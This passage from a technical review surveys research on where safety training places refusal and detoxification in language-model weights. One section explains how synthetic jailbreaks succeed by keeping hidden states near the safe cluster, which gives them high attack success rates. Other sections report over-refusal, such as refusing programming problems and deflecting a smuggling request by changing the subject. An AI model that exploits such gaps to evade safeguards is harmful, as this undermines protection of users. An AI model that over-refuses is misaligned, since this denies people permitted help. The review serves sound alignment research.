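For an input a, the update adds σ(vᵀa)u to the output, so v determines which inputs trigger it.

Suppose the original matrix W copies a two-number input into the first two of three outputs and always leaves the third at zero. Then u = (0, 0, 1) spans its left null space. Let σ = 2 and v = (0, 1), so the update responds only to the second input number.

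For a safe input (1, 0.1), vᵀa = 0.1 and the output changes from (1, 0.1, 0) to (1, 0.1, 0.2). For an unsafe input (0.6, 0.8), vᵀa = 0.8 and the output changes from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0.6, 0.8, 1.6). If a later module triggers refusal whenever the third number is at least 1, the model refuses only the unsafe input. The first two numbers, which hold everything the old matrix computed, do not change.

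Jain and colleagues summarise the mechanism as aligning unsafe inputs with the null space of the weights. In the example, the unsafe input keeps its old output and gains a component that the old matrix could not have produced. The summary is easy to misread, because an input in a matrix's ordinary null space produces no output.

The rank-one example also differs from adding the same vector to every input, because u is fixed but v makes the amount of u added depend on the input. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO, to a first approximation, as adding one fixed direction to the model's final hidden state. The gap between the log-probabilities of two particular next tokens is a linear function of that state, but the two tokens differ from one training pair to another, and across a whole answer the argument is exact only at the point where the preferred and rejected answers diverge. A fixed direction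 also can't represent arbitrary behaviour that depends on context.

### One dominant direction for unsafe inputs

If ΔW shifts the activations of unsafe inputs but barely shifts those of safe ones, the two sets of activations should separate. Jain and colleagues found this separation after the first MLP matrix, especially in the deeper layers. It was larger for DPO and unlearning than for supervised fine-tuning.

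Unsafe activations also came to vary mainly along one direction. After DPO, the direction with the most variance accounted for about 62% of the total variance for unsafe inputs and 12% for safe ones. This share is the largest singular value of each group's covariance matrix divided by the nuclear norm (the sum of all the singular values).

The worked example produces the same effect. Two unsafe inputs with vᵀa of 0.8 and 0.6 do not differ along u before the update, but differ by 0.4 after it. The covariance calculation subtracts the average, which removes the shift that the inputs share, so it measures only these differences. Unsafe activations therefore "collapse" only in a relative sense, because the spread along one direction grows until it dominates the spread along the others.

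Safety training also made the model's output less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones. One would expect this when every unsafe input has the same correct answer.

### Moving the weights along ΔW

These measurements are correlational, so Jain and colleagues also intervened on the weights. They set

W_α = W_before + αΔW

and varied α from 0 to 1.5. At 0 the model is as it was before safety training, at 1 it is the trained model, and above 1 it has gone past the point where training stopped. If ΔW acts mainly on unsafe inputs, raising α should strengthen refusal and leave safe answers mostly alone.

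In the worked example, the third output number is 2α times vᵀa, and the model refuses when it reaches 1:

| Input | vᵀa | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unsafe | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 (refuses) | 2.4 (refuses) |
| Unsafe, partly disguised | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 (refuses) |
| Unsafe, looks safe | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The groups of safe and unsafe activations moved further apart as α rose. In models with supervised safety training, raising α above 1 made attacks less successful with little loss of performance on safe instructions, much as in the third row of the table. The DPO and unlearning models showed no such improvement. Their training had already separated the two groups more, so they may have been near the point where further separation stops helping.

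Updates from different methods were partly interchangeable. Adding the unlearning update to the supervised model made it more resistant to attack while keeping its accuracy on safe instructions. The two methods seem to have produced related changes, although both started from the same weights and used the same training data.

*Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) proposes the same step for full-sized language models. With θ₀ for the weights after SFT and θ₁ for the weights after preference training, the new weights are

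θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

Here α measures only the distance past the trained model, so 0.5 in this formula corresponds to 1.5 in Jain and colleagues' version. The method assumes that a better-aligned model lies further along the line. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that whether this assumption holds depends on the training method, and that it is most plausible when training stopped early.

### Unsafe inputs that never trigger the update

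An update that responds only to certain inputs can miss an unsafe input that doesn't resemble them. In the last row of the table, a harmful input has the same hidden state as a safe one, so raising α until the model refused the harmful input would make it refuse the safe one too.

Jain and colleagues tested this with artificial counterparts of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's refusal training. One kind combined a safe operator with an unsafe one, and another mixed text from both kinds of branch. The last used an operator that was missing from the safety data but made exactly the same substitution as one that was included. The table gives results at the higher of the two learning rates they used.

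| Safety training | Safe instructions followed | Unsafe instructions refused | Attack success: mixed operators | Attack success: mixed text | Attack success: unfamiliar operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.9% | 99.8% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 98.6% | 99.6% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 99.8% | 99.9% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

The model complied with at least 96% of requests that used the unfamiliar operator, even though it had learned in pretraining what the operator does and refused equivalent requests that used a familiar one. Safety training must therefore have tied refusal to something narrower than the meaning of the request.

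When an attack succeeded, the hidden states were close to those of safe inputs, and ΔW barely responded to them. Some of this similarity is expected, because the researchers examined only successful attacks. But when they gradually strengthened an attack in a separate test, the hidden states moved steadily towards the safe group. That supports their explanation that these attacks succeed because they don't trigger the update.

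DPO and unlearning protected against mixed operators much better than supervised training did, but they gave almost no protection against the other attacks. A wider gap between ordinary safe and unsafe inputs is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will treat an unusual input.

### The Llama checks and the missing attention analysis

To test whether the findings carry over to real language models, Jain and colleagues used GPT-4 to help write 500 safe and 500 unsafe operator-and-operand prompts. The chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B separated the two groups. In Llama-2, the difference between the chat and base weights also wrote mostly into the left null space of the base weights. Activations on unsafe prompts had moved further than those on safe prompts from the space the base model's activations occupy.

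The Llama-2 evidence is weaker than the evidence from the artificial experiment. No version of Llama-2 with only instruction training is public, so the researchers couldn't isolate the safety update. The Llama-2 analysis also lacks a control like the one that made the left-null-space result convincing in the small model.

The analysis of ΔW in the small model has a larger gap, because it covers only MLP modules, mainly in the last two layers. Harm in this language depends on the combination of an operator and a text at different token positions, and an MLP can respond to that combination only if attention has already brought the two together. The pretrained attention weights may already have done this, or safety training may have adjusted them. Jain and colleagues' measurements can't distinguish these possibilities, so they are not evidence that refusal training leaves attention unchanged.

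### How DPO makes a model less toxic

Another group of experiments examines DPO at the level of individual neurons, in models trained on real text. These experiments deal with toxic language, such as insults and swearing, rather than refusal. After DPO, the model continues a prompt more politely instead of declining to answer.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. These "toxic neurons" promote swear words and insults when active. DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic output.

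The toxic neurons became less active even though their weights hardly changed. Every weight matrix and vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues attributed the drop in activity to many small changes in earlier MLP modules, which added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the region where the toxic neurons respond.

Most of the neurons that produced this offset were nominally inactive. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, outputs small negative values instead of exact zeros for many negative inputs. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and training shifts its output vector, the neuron adds −0.1 times that shift to the residual stream. Each contribution is negligible, but they add up across the 4,096 neurons in each layer.

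This looks unlike the wrapper in the counting experiment, which a few deletions could remove. Lee and colleagues suggested that DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model spreads the change thinly, whereas ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such penalty, can make large local changes. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training without the penalty. The two studies also differ in task, data and model.

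#### Why a few toxic neurons are not enough

In Lee and colleagues' account, DPO's changes across the network reduce toxicity by quietening a few neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the claim about neurons in four models. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to the average values they have after DPO and left the rest of the model alone. If DPO works mainly by quietening these neurons, this should produce most of the reduction in toxicity.

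| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | With only the toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The earlier account thus misses most of the effect even in GPT-2, the model it came from. (The GPT-2 scores differ from Lee and colleagues' because the two groups used different toxicity classifiers.)

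Yang and colleagues then measured how much every MLP neuron contributed to the toxic direction before and after DPO. Between 52% and 58% of neurons, depending on the model, moved the residual stream away from toxicity, and the rest moved it towards toxicity. These opposing changes largely cancelled, leaving a net improvement. Among the neurons that reduced toxicity, those with toxic output vectors became less active, and those with vectors pointing the opposite way became more active.

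Giving all the helpful neurons their post-DPO activations reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, and by more in GPT-2 and Mistral. This test is circular, because the researchers had selected these neurons, about half of the total, for having moved in the right direction. A second test avoided the problem by using no activations from the DPO model. The researchers took the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the toxic direction or its opposite and changed each activation by 1% in the direction that should lower toxicity. All four models then scored at or below the toxicity level that DPO had reached, though they continued ordinary text somewhat less accurately. Small changes across a large part of the network can evidently reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

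The details remain uncertain, partly because Yang and colleagues treated toxicity as a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, the same neuron could reduce toxicity along one and increase it along another. They also took their probe from the last layer, which may partly explain why later layers seemed to contribute most.

Jain and colleagues' finding that a few directions dominate ΔW is compatible with a change spread over nearly all neurons, because a single direction in a space of 768 neurons can have a non-zero entry for every neuron. A search for a small set of "safety neurons" could therefore fail even if the update were nearly rank one.

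### The order of pretraining can change where refusal forms

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which refusal does depend on attention. They trained a two-layer transformer on two tasks, copying the first or the last token of a five-token string. Each question followed four solved examples, from which the model had to infer which token to copy.

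The researchers varied only the order of the training data. Under the balanced curriculum, both tasks were equally common throughout. Under the imbalanced one, copying the last token made up 90% of the examples at first and fell gradually to 50%. They trained 100 models on each curriculum, with different random starting weights. All 100 imbalanced models learned to solve new examples of both tasks, but only 22 of the balanced models did. The rest mostly seem to have memorised their training data.

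Bruijns and colleagues then trained the successful models to refuse one task and keep doing the other. Balanced models often refused both tasks, especially early in this training. Imbalanced models rarely did, whichever task they were trained to refuse.

To explain the difference, the researchers replaced the output of the second attention module with its average in models that had not yet had refusal training. In balanced models, accuracy fell to 51.9% on copying the first token and 42.9% on copying the last, roughly what guessing between the two tokens would give. In imbalanced models, it fell to 2% on copying the first token but stayed at 99% on copying the last. The balanced models used one pathway for both tasks, while the imbalanced models used largely separate ones.

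Refusal then formed in the parts that each model already used for its tasks. In balanced models, activation patching could trigger refusal through the keys of the second attention module but not through the MLP. In imbalanced models, it could do so through both the attention module and the MLP. Two models with the same architecture and refusal training can therefore carry refusal in different modules because their pretraining data came in a different order. Whether large base models already contain what refusal uses is disputed.

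The comparison of refusal training depends on the 22 balanced models that learned both tasks, and these models may be unusual in other ways. But across other training settings, models with more separate pathways also refused the wrong task less often, including the few balanced models that had developed them. This suggests that separation matters more than the curriculum. It is unclear how far this applies to large models, which learn thousands of overlapping skills.

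A second experiment used short artificial profiles of people, with rules such as "anyone named Bob must be a builder." During pretraining, a constant 40% of the profiles broke the rules for some models. For others, the share rose from 5% to 80%, so they saw mostly correct profiles first. All the models then trained on correct profiles only. Afterward, both groups almost never broke the rules in free writing. But on prompts that tested a particular rule, the models that had started with mostly correct profiles assigned lower probability to answers that broke it. They also relied more on attention in the first layer to connect the name with the rule.

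## Training only chosen layers and modules with small adapters

Researchers can confine safety training to a few chosen matrices and check whether the model learns to refuse. This tests whether a change in one place is enough to produce refusal, which can't be determined by comparing weights.

### Refusal training at rank 1

*LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) uses this approach to try to reduce the "safety tax", the drop in mathematics and code scores that tends to follow safety training. Developers add this safety training because training a model to reason at length often weakens its safety. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that full training changes much more of the model than refusal requires.

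The experiments used three models from DeepSeek's R1-Distill series, which learned to reason from the outputs of the larger R1 model. Two use the Qwen architecture (7 and 14 billion parameters) and one uses Llama (8 billion). Each example in the safety data consists of a harmful request, one short thought that the model should not answer it, and a refusal. Full training ran for five passes through the data and adapter training for ten. The standard adapter had rank 1 and covered the three MLP matrices in every layer.

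To measure safety, the researchers gave each model 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test and had a separate model, Llama Guard 3, judge the answers. The safety score is the share it judged safe. The researchers measured reasoning with competition mathematics (AIME 2024), science questions (GPQA) and two sets of programming problems.

Full training made the models safe but lowered their reasoning scores, while adapters made them similarly safe and mostly preserved their reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the best adapter checkpoints beat the original model on every reasoning test and scored about 0.03 lower on safety than full training. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the adapters matched full training on safety, and reasoning scores fell slightly.

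The update from full training had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model. A rank-1 adapter evidently didn't need all those directions. When the researchers tried higher ranks, reasoning declined, though only a little up to rank 8. Safety dropped between rank 4 and rank 64, but full training did better than rank 64. The researchers suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to optimise. "Rank 1" refers to each matrix separately, so an adapter on three matrices in each of 48 layers makes 144 rank-one changes.

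The evidence against full training is weaker than the evidence for small adapters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that the fully trained model often refused programming problems unless the test supplied the beginning of an answer. Some of the measured loss in reasoning was therefore over-refusal, which is unsurprising because every training example ended in a refusal. They also used the same learning rate for both methods. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, set the rate for full training at one-fifth of the rate for adapters. Full training at a lower rate might have done less damage.

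### The up-projection and the middle layers

Adapting only the MLP matrices of the 14-billion-parameter model gave about the same balance of safety and reasoning as adapting both the MLP and attention matrices. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test attention alone, so their result does not rule out that adapting only attention could also make the model refuse.

They then adapted one MLP matrix at a time. Adapting only the up matrix often worked as well as adapting all three, and worked better on the two programming tests. Adapting only the gate or only the down matrix worked less well, noticeably so for down. The number of trained parameters can't explain the differences between the matrices, because a rank-1 adapter is the same size on each.

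The SwiGLU formula shows how an adapter on the up matrix differs from one on the down matrix. Suppose the adapter responds to one direction a of the residual stream and spreads its response over the neurons according to a vector b. With a scaling constant c, the MLP's output for an input x changes by

c (x·a) (b ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

The gate still scales each neuron's output, so the adapter has almost no effect through neurons whose gates are nearly closed, and the vector it adds to the residual stream depends on which gates are open. By contrast, a rank-1 adapter on the down matrix always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector.

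Xue and Mirzasoleiman connect the rank-1 result to evidence that a single direction in a model's hidden states can control refusal. But of the adapters compared, only the one on the down matrix writes one fixed direction per layer, and it worked worst. The success of a rank-1 change to the up matrix is therefore weak evidence that refusal is one-dimensional.

How much a matrix's weights change may not show how well an adapter on that matrix will work. The gate and up matrices changed most in Chen and colleagues' PreSafe models, yet Xue and Mirzasoleiman got a worse result from a gate adapter alone than from an up adapter of the same shape and size.

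To test which layers mattered, the researchers adapted the up matrix in 16 of the 48 layers at a time. Adapting layers 17 to 32 worked as well as adapting all 48 on mathematics and science, and slightly worse on programming. Adapting layers 5 to 20 or layers 25 to 40 worked noticeably worse.

These three blocks overlap, so the experiment can't locate the effect precisely. The early block also includes layers 17 to 20, and the late block also includes layers 25 to 32, so only layers 21 to 24 are unique to the middle block. Those four layers may be especially useful, or the adapter may need layers on both sides of them. The middle of the network may also be a good place to fine-tune for many purposes, as Harada and colleagues' results without safety data suggest.

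The smallest successful adapter has very few parameters. The reasoning model shares its architecture with Qwen2.5-14B, whose configuration file on Hugging Face lists a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, 13,824 neurons per MLP module and 48 layers. Vultr's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B* confirms the stream size and number of layers for the reasoning model. A rank-1 adapter on one up matrix therefore has 5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944 parameters.

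| Adapted up matrices | Trained parameters | Share of 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 18,944 | 0.0001% |
| Middle 16 layers | 303,104 | 0.002% |
| All 48 layers | 909,312 | 0.006% |

Stored in 16-bit precision, the adapter for the middle 16 layers would take up about 0.6 megabytes.

### How extra rank can erase an old skill

Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a theory of why small adapters preserve reasoning. They model the transformer as a single matrix that already performs an old task perfectly and must learn a new one. The old task stands for reasoning and the new one for refusal. The theory assumes that each task's inputs lie mainly in directions at right angles to the other's, with a little noise in all other directions.

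The best matrix for the new task alone responds only to the new signal, because any response to noise adds error. It does not respond to any of the directions that the old task uses, so full training that runs to the end erases the old task. The error on the old task rises to at least C, the error of a matrix that always outputs zero.

An adapter of rank r can't change that many directions. If the new task needs rank r_new, the adapter has a spare rank, or overshoot, of

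Δ = max(r − r_new, 0)

Once the adapter has learned the new task, training uses the spare rank to remove the strongest parts of the old matrix, since this reduces the response to noise most. Let s_old be the stable rank of the old matrix. If the noise is small enough and the new task's signal strong enough, the error on the old task is at most about

C × Δ / s_old

Suppose the new task needs rank 1 and the old matrix has 100 equal singular values, so s_old = 100. A rank-1 adapter has no spare rank and leaves the old task intact. A rank-8 adapter erases 7 of the 100 directions and raises the error to 7% of C, and a rank-64 adapter raises it to 63%. If the old matrix had only 10 equal singular values, a rank-8 adapter would raise the error to 70% of C. A skill that uses many directions therefore tolerates spare rank better than one that uses few.

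The adapter can also be too small to learn the new task, which happens when the task's stable rank is well above the adapter's rank r. Small adapters are therefore best suited to adding a simple new behaviour to a model that already has a complex skill. Xue and Mirzasoleiman describe refusal as the simple behaviour and reasoning as the complex skill.

The theory could also explain why full safety training produces high-rank updates. In this model, the full update is the new matrix minus the old one, so much of its rank can come from the skill it erases. A stable rank of 40 to 100 would then be a poor measure of how many directions refusal needs. The theory only partly fits the experiments, though. It predicts the decline in reasoning at higher ranks, but not the drop in safety between ranks 4 and 64. Real training also stops long before the endpoint the theory describes.

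The researchers also gave safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and measured how well it kept its performance on three language-understanding tasks. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. The researchers suggest that following instructions uses fewer directions than reasoning and so tolerates less overshoot, but they did not measure the dimension of either skill, and this model was far smaller than the others. The result does show that the success of rank-1 adapters depends on the starting model.

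One relevant difference may be how much refusal behaviour the model already has. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* reports that reasoning training masks a model's original safety mechanisms without removing them, and that LoRA adapters on a few layers can restore safe behaviour. If this is true of the R1-Distill models, a rank-1 adapter may only need to reactivate those existing mechanisms.

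Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tested whether refusal depends on the original model's most-used directions. They removed everything in a rank-4 adapter that read from or wrote to the 64 strongest singular directions of the original matrix. Safety fell, but scaling up the rest of the adapter compensated. The adapter can therefore produce refusal largely without those directions, which agrees with Jain and colleagues' finding that safety updates write mostly outside the original matrix's main outputs. The effect on reasoning was modest and varied between tests.

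### Sparse-autoencoder features as a starting point

Wang and colleagues also trained adapters in selected layers, but they started from base models and chose the adapter's initial directions. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a set of thousands. Each feature has a direction in the hidden state, and many correspond to recognisable concepts.

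SAILS finds the features whose activity differs most between safe and unsafe answers. It combines the directions of these features into a small subspace and initializes the LoRA matrix B in that subspace instead of at zero. Safe LoRA, a method for protecting models during later fine-tuning, derives its subspace from the difference between aligned and unaligned weights.

The training data contained 11,532 examples of safe replies to hostile prompts and 2,883 ordinary instructions. In Gemma-2-2B, SAILS raised the share of safe answers from 52.8% to 96.8%. Ordinary LoRA reached 87.6% and full fine-tuning 89.2%. Wang and colleagues then varied which of the model's 26 layers they adapted:

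| Layers adapted with SAILS | Safe answers | Mean harm score (1 is best, 5 worst) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.4% | 1.27 |
| 15 | 95.4% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 96.2% | 1.21 |
| 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 96.8% | 1.17 |
| All 26 | 92.4% | 1.38 |

They conclude that layers 15 and 20 work better than layers 5 and 10, but the differences are small, and layers 5 and 15 gave the same share of safe answers. It seems more important that layer 5 worked so well, because the features of safe and unsafe answers barely separate in the first few layers and become almost fully separate only in layers 15 to 23. A change in layer 5 affects the input to every later layer, so training can evidently produce safe behaviour by changing a layer well before those where the features clearly separate.

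Adapting all 26 layers did worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise from layers that hold little information about safety. Their initialisation may be the cause, because SAILS has to choose safety directions even in layers that have few. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used standard initialisation and found no harm from adapting all the layers.

The settings for SAILS list the attention output matrix as the only adapted matrix. If so, adapting attention can produce the change without any MLP adapter, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test. But Wang and colleagues may have adapted more than the settings indicate. They say that each adapted layer adds about 0.02% of the model's parameters, which makes 0.08% for four layers, yet they report 0.24% in total.

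Wang and colleagues' results on rank also differ sharply from Xue and Mirzasoleiman's. In Wang and colleagues' tests, rank 1 gave the lowest share of safe answers, at 86.2%, compared with 96.8% for rank 16 and 92.4% for rank 32. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught reasoning models one stock thought followed by a refusal, with adapters in all 48 layers. Wang and colleagues taught a base model a variety of safe replies through only four layers, which plausibly requires a higher rank in each layer.

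In the study by Wang and colleagues, a "safe" answer isn't always an explicit refusal. One trained model answered a request about smuggling by asking who the user's favourite superhero was. The researchers count changes of topic and expressions of confusion among the model's refusal patterns, so the adapters may have learned, in part, to avoid giving useful answers.

### Reasoning adapters rely on the MLP too

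If MLP adapters work well for safety, this could be because refusal depends on the MLP or because MLP adapters work well for fine-tuning in general. For comparison, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025, *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*) trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of DeepSeek R1's reasoning, with a rank-1 adapter on every attention and MLP matrix. The adapters achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, depending on the test.

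Ward and colleagues then removed either all the attention adapters or all the MLP adapters from the trained model:

| Test | Original model | Full adapter | Attention adapters removed | MLP adapters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 36.7% | 13.3% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 51.5% | 50.5% |

Removing the MLP adapters hurt performance more on all three tests, although the difference on GPQA was only one point. So a strong dependence on MLP adapters is not specific to safety. When the researchers removed adapters one at a time, those on the gate matrix had the largest average effect on the model's predictions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that the up matrix worked best for refusal, but they trained a separate adapter for each matrix, whereas removing part of an adapter that was trained as a whole shows what the finished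 adapter relies on.

Size may also contribute, because this model's MLP matrices are larger than its attention matrices, which gives the MLP adapters about three times as many parameters. It is also not unusual for a small adapter to match full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* summarises research from Thinking Machines Lab in which well-configured LoRA did so. Neither the small size of safety adapters nor their bias toward the MLP is therefore good evidence that refusal has a distinctive place in the network.

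### Editing a selected circuit and its opposite

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) restricted training more finely, to individual channels of the MLP down-projection matrices. They started from six instruction-tuned models that already refused some harmful requests, and tried to strengthen refusal for one category of request at a time, such as crime or hate.

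They first gave the model a harmful request followed by the opening words of a refusal, then the same request followed by the opening words of a compliant answer. A gradient-based method estimated how much each channel contributed to the difference in the model's next-token predictions. The researchers kept the highest-scoring 15% or 20% of channels, less than 5% of the model's parameters, and called them the refusal circuit. They then trained two copies of the model, one to refuse (θ⁺) and one to comply (θ⁻), and let only the circuit change. The edited weights are

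θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where θ₀ is the original model and α sets the strength of the edit.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the edit for crime raised refusal of harmful requests from 42.2% to 83.6%, while the model refused 2.6% of harmless ones. Training the down matrices without selecting channels raised refusal of harmful requests to 86.0%, but the model also refused 15.4% of harmless ones. Selecting channels made refusal more precise in this case, though it did not help in every category.

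The selected channels in this Llama model were concentrated in layers 1 to 6 and the last layer, with few in the middle. This is nearly the reverse of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's result, but the two studies changed different matrices in different kinds of models. The selection method may also be biased towards early layers. Because it compares two continuations of the same harmful request, it could select channels that process the words of a refusal, even if those channels don't help detect harm.

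On average, about 73% of the channels selected for one category's circuit were also selected for another's, compared with 20% expected by chance. Kasliwal and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared refusal network, but some of the overlap could come from their use of the same refusal and compliance openings for every category.

To check that the selected channels mattered, the researchers repeated the edit with an equal number of the lowest-scoring channels. They kept the training data, settings and edit strength the same. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused.

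| Category | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Lowest-scoring channels | Highest-scoring channels | Gemma-3-4B: original | Lowest-scoring channels | Highest-scoring channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42.2 | 65.0 | 83.6 | 34.8 | 79.8 | 90.8 |
| Hate | 61.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 64.6 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Health | 12.2 | 19.0 | 51.4 | 4.6 | 62.6 | 52.2 |
| Legal | 4.4 | 18.8 | 42.6 | 1.0 | 27.2 | 36.8 |
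| Sexual | 8.4 | 46.2 | 63.8 | 8.0 | 70.6 | 74.2 |

In Llama, the highest-scoring channels produced about 20 points more refusal on average, which supports the selection method. In Gemma, the average advantage was under 4 points. The lowest-scoring channels produced more refusal in Gemma's health category, but they raised refusals of harmless prompts there to 26.4%. Kasliwal and colleagues write that these channels achieve substantial refusal only for crime and hate, but their figures for sexual content contradict this.

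By the study's measure, the lowest-scoring channels contribute least to refusal in the original model, yet training them still raised Gemma's refusal of crime requests from 34.8% to 79.8%. Similarly, an adapter's success in the up matrix or the middle layers shows only that a safety change can be made there. To find where ordinary training made its change, researchers need to examine the weights of normally aligned models. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) did this and found that MLP weights transferred much more refusal to base models than attention weights did. Its search for the most useful MLP block always chose layers 8 to 11 first.

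## Swapping hidden states and weights between two checkpoints

Normally aligned models can be examined by combining parts of two finished checkpoints. Because ordinary post-training doesn't reorder neurons, a hidden state or weight matrix from the aligned model will usually work in the base model, and vice versa. If inserting a piece of the aligned model makes the base model refuse, that piece carries at least part of the change.

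### Copying a hidden state

In cross-checkpoint activation patching, one model (the donor) supplies a hidden state and the other (the recipient) receives it. There are four steps:

1. Run both models on the same prompt and measure how strongly each favours refusal. One measure is the logit of a refusal's first word minus the logit of a compliant answer's first word. (Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities.)
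2. Save the donor's hidden state at a chosen layer and chosen token positions.
3. Run the recipient again and overwrite its state there with the saved one. The recipient's own layers do the rest of the computation.
4. Measure the preference for refusal again.

The restoration score expresses the result as a share of the original difference between the models:

R = (m_patched − m_recipient) / (m_donor − m_recipient)

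Suppose the base model's preference for refusal is −4 and the aligned model's is 6. If patching raises the base model's to 3.5, it closes 7.5 points of the 10-point gap, so R is 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it transferred the whole difference. Researchers can also patch the base model's state into the aligned model to see whether it stops refusing. Some continue patching throughout an answer, with both models running in lockstep, to find the depth at which refusal appears.

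### Why the best layer to patch may not have changed

The residual stream after layer 10 contains everything the first ten layers have added to it. Copying the full stream at every position therefore has the same effect as giving the recipient the donor's embeddings and first ten layers. The score for layer 10 includes every change training made in or before that layer, even if layer 10 itself stayed the same.

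For example, take a model with five layers in which safety training changed only layer 2. That layer now adds a harm signal at the position of a harmful word. Attention in layer 4 moves the signal to the last position, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. Layer 4 already moved such signals before safety training. The restoration score depends on both the layer and the positions that the researcher copies:

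| State copied after | All positions | Harmful word only | Last position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Layer 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Layer 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Layer 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Copying all positions makes layers 3, 4 and 5 look as important as layer 2. Copying only the last position first works at layer 4, although training did not change that layer's weights. Copying the state at the harmful word stops working after layer 4, because the last position has already received information from the recipient's own state at that word. The best clue to where training made its change is the layer where the all-positions score rises, not the layer where it is highest.

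*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes the final layer as the dominant causal location of refusal. It compared an aligned model with a copy that had gone through further, harmless fine-tuning. Patching the aligned model's final-layer state into the copy, at the position of the first generated token, restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal. But the model computes its next-token scores directly from this state, so patching it would transfer almost any difference between the two models. The result is therefore not evidence that fine-tuning damaged the final layer.

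*Represented but misread* gives an example of early weights whose effects appear elsewhere. In its main task, models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The measure, d′, is 0 when a model's answers don't separate the two kinds of text and negative when they rank them in the wrong order. On textbook summaries, base Apertus scored 0.43 and the supervised fine-tuned version scored −0.04.

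A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one scored 0.59, while the opposite hybrid scored −0.50. The early weights were therefore enough to carry the difference, but both hybrids fell outside the range of the two original models. Mixing weights can evidently have effects of its own, so any single restoration score calls for caution.

Patching states at layer 16 showed that the difference was by then in the states for the question after the text. The base model's score dropped to −0.42 when it received the fine-tuned model's states for the question, but was still 0.43 when it received those for the text itself. In Apertus, the text states carried part of the difference up to layer 12, just as the harmful word carries it before layer 4 in the example. In OLMo 2, the text states carried none of it at any layer tested.

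#### A few positions in the prompt

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, found a similar concentration for refusal. When a model generates text, it caches the attention keys and values of earlier tokens for later tokens to attend to. The researchers trained LoRA adapters on three instruction-tuned models for 12 behaviours, including refusal of harmless requests. They then had the original model generate answers from the fine-tuned model's cache, and vice versa.

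The original model refused when given the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly stopped refusing when given the original model's cache. Swapping caches had the same effect on response styles such as always answering in German, but skills such as extracting structured records mostly didn't transfer.

In Qwen2.5-7B, Loos and Eberle also replaced the cache one token at a time. The output distribution shifted most when they replaced it at a few tokens of the system prompt and the chat template (the fixed markers around a user's message), which were identical in every training example. Fine-tuning may have stored the behaviour at these positions because they were always present. The training method may partly explain the pattern, because models trained at higher learning rates or with full fine-tuning relied less on the cache. The model also refused harmful and harmless requests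 alike, so it didn't need to detect harm.

### The layer 8 result in Llama-3.2-1B

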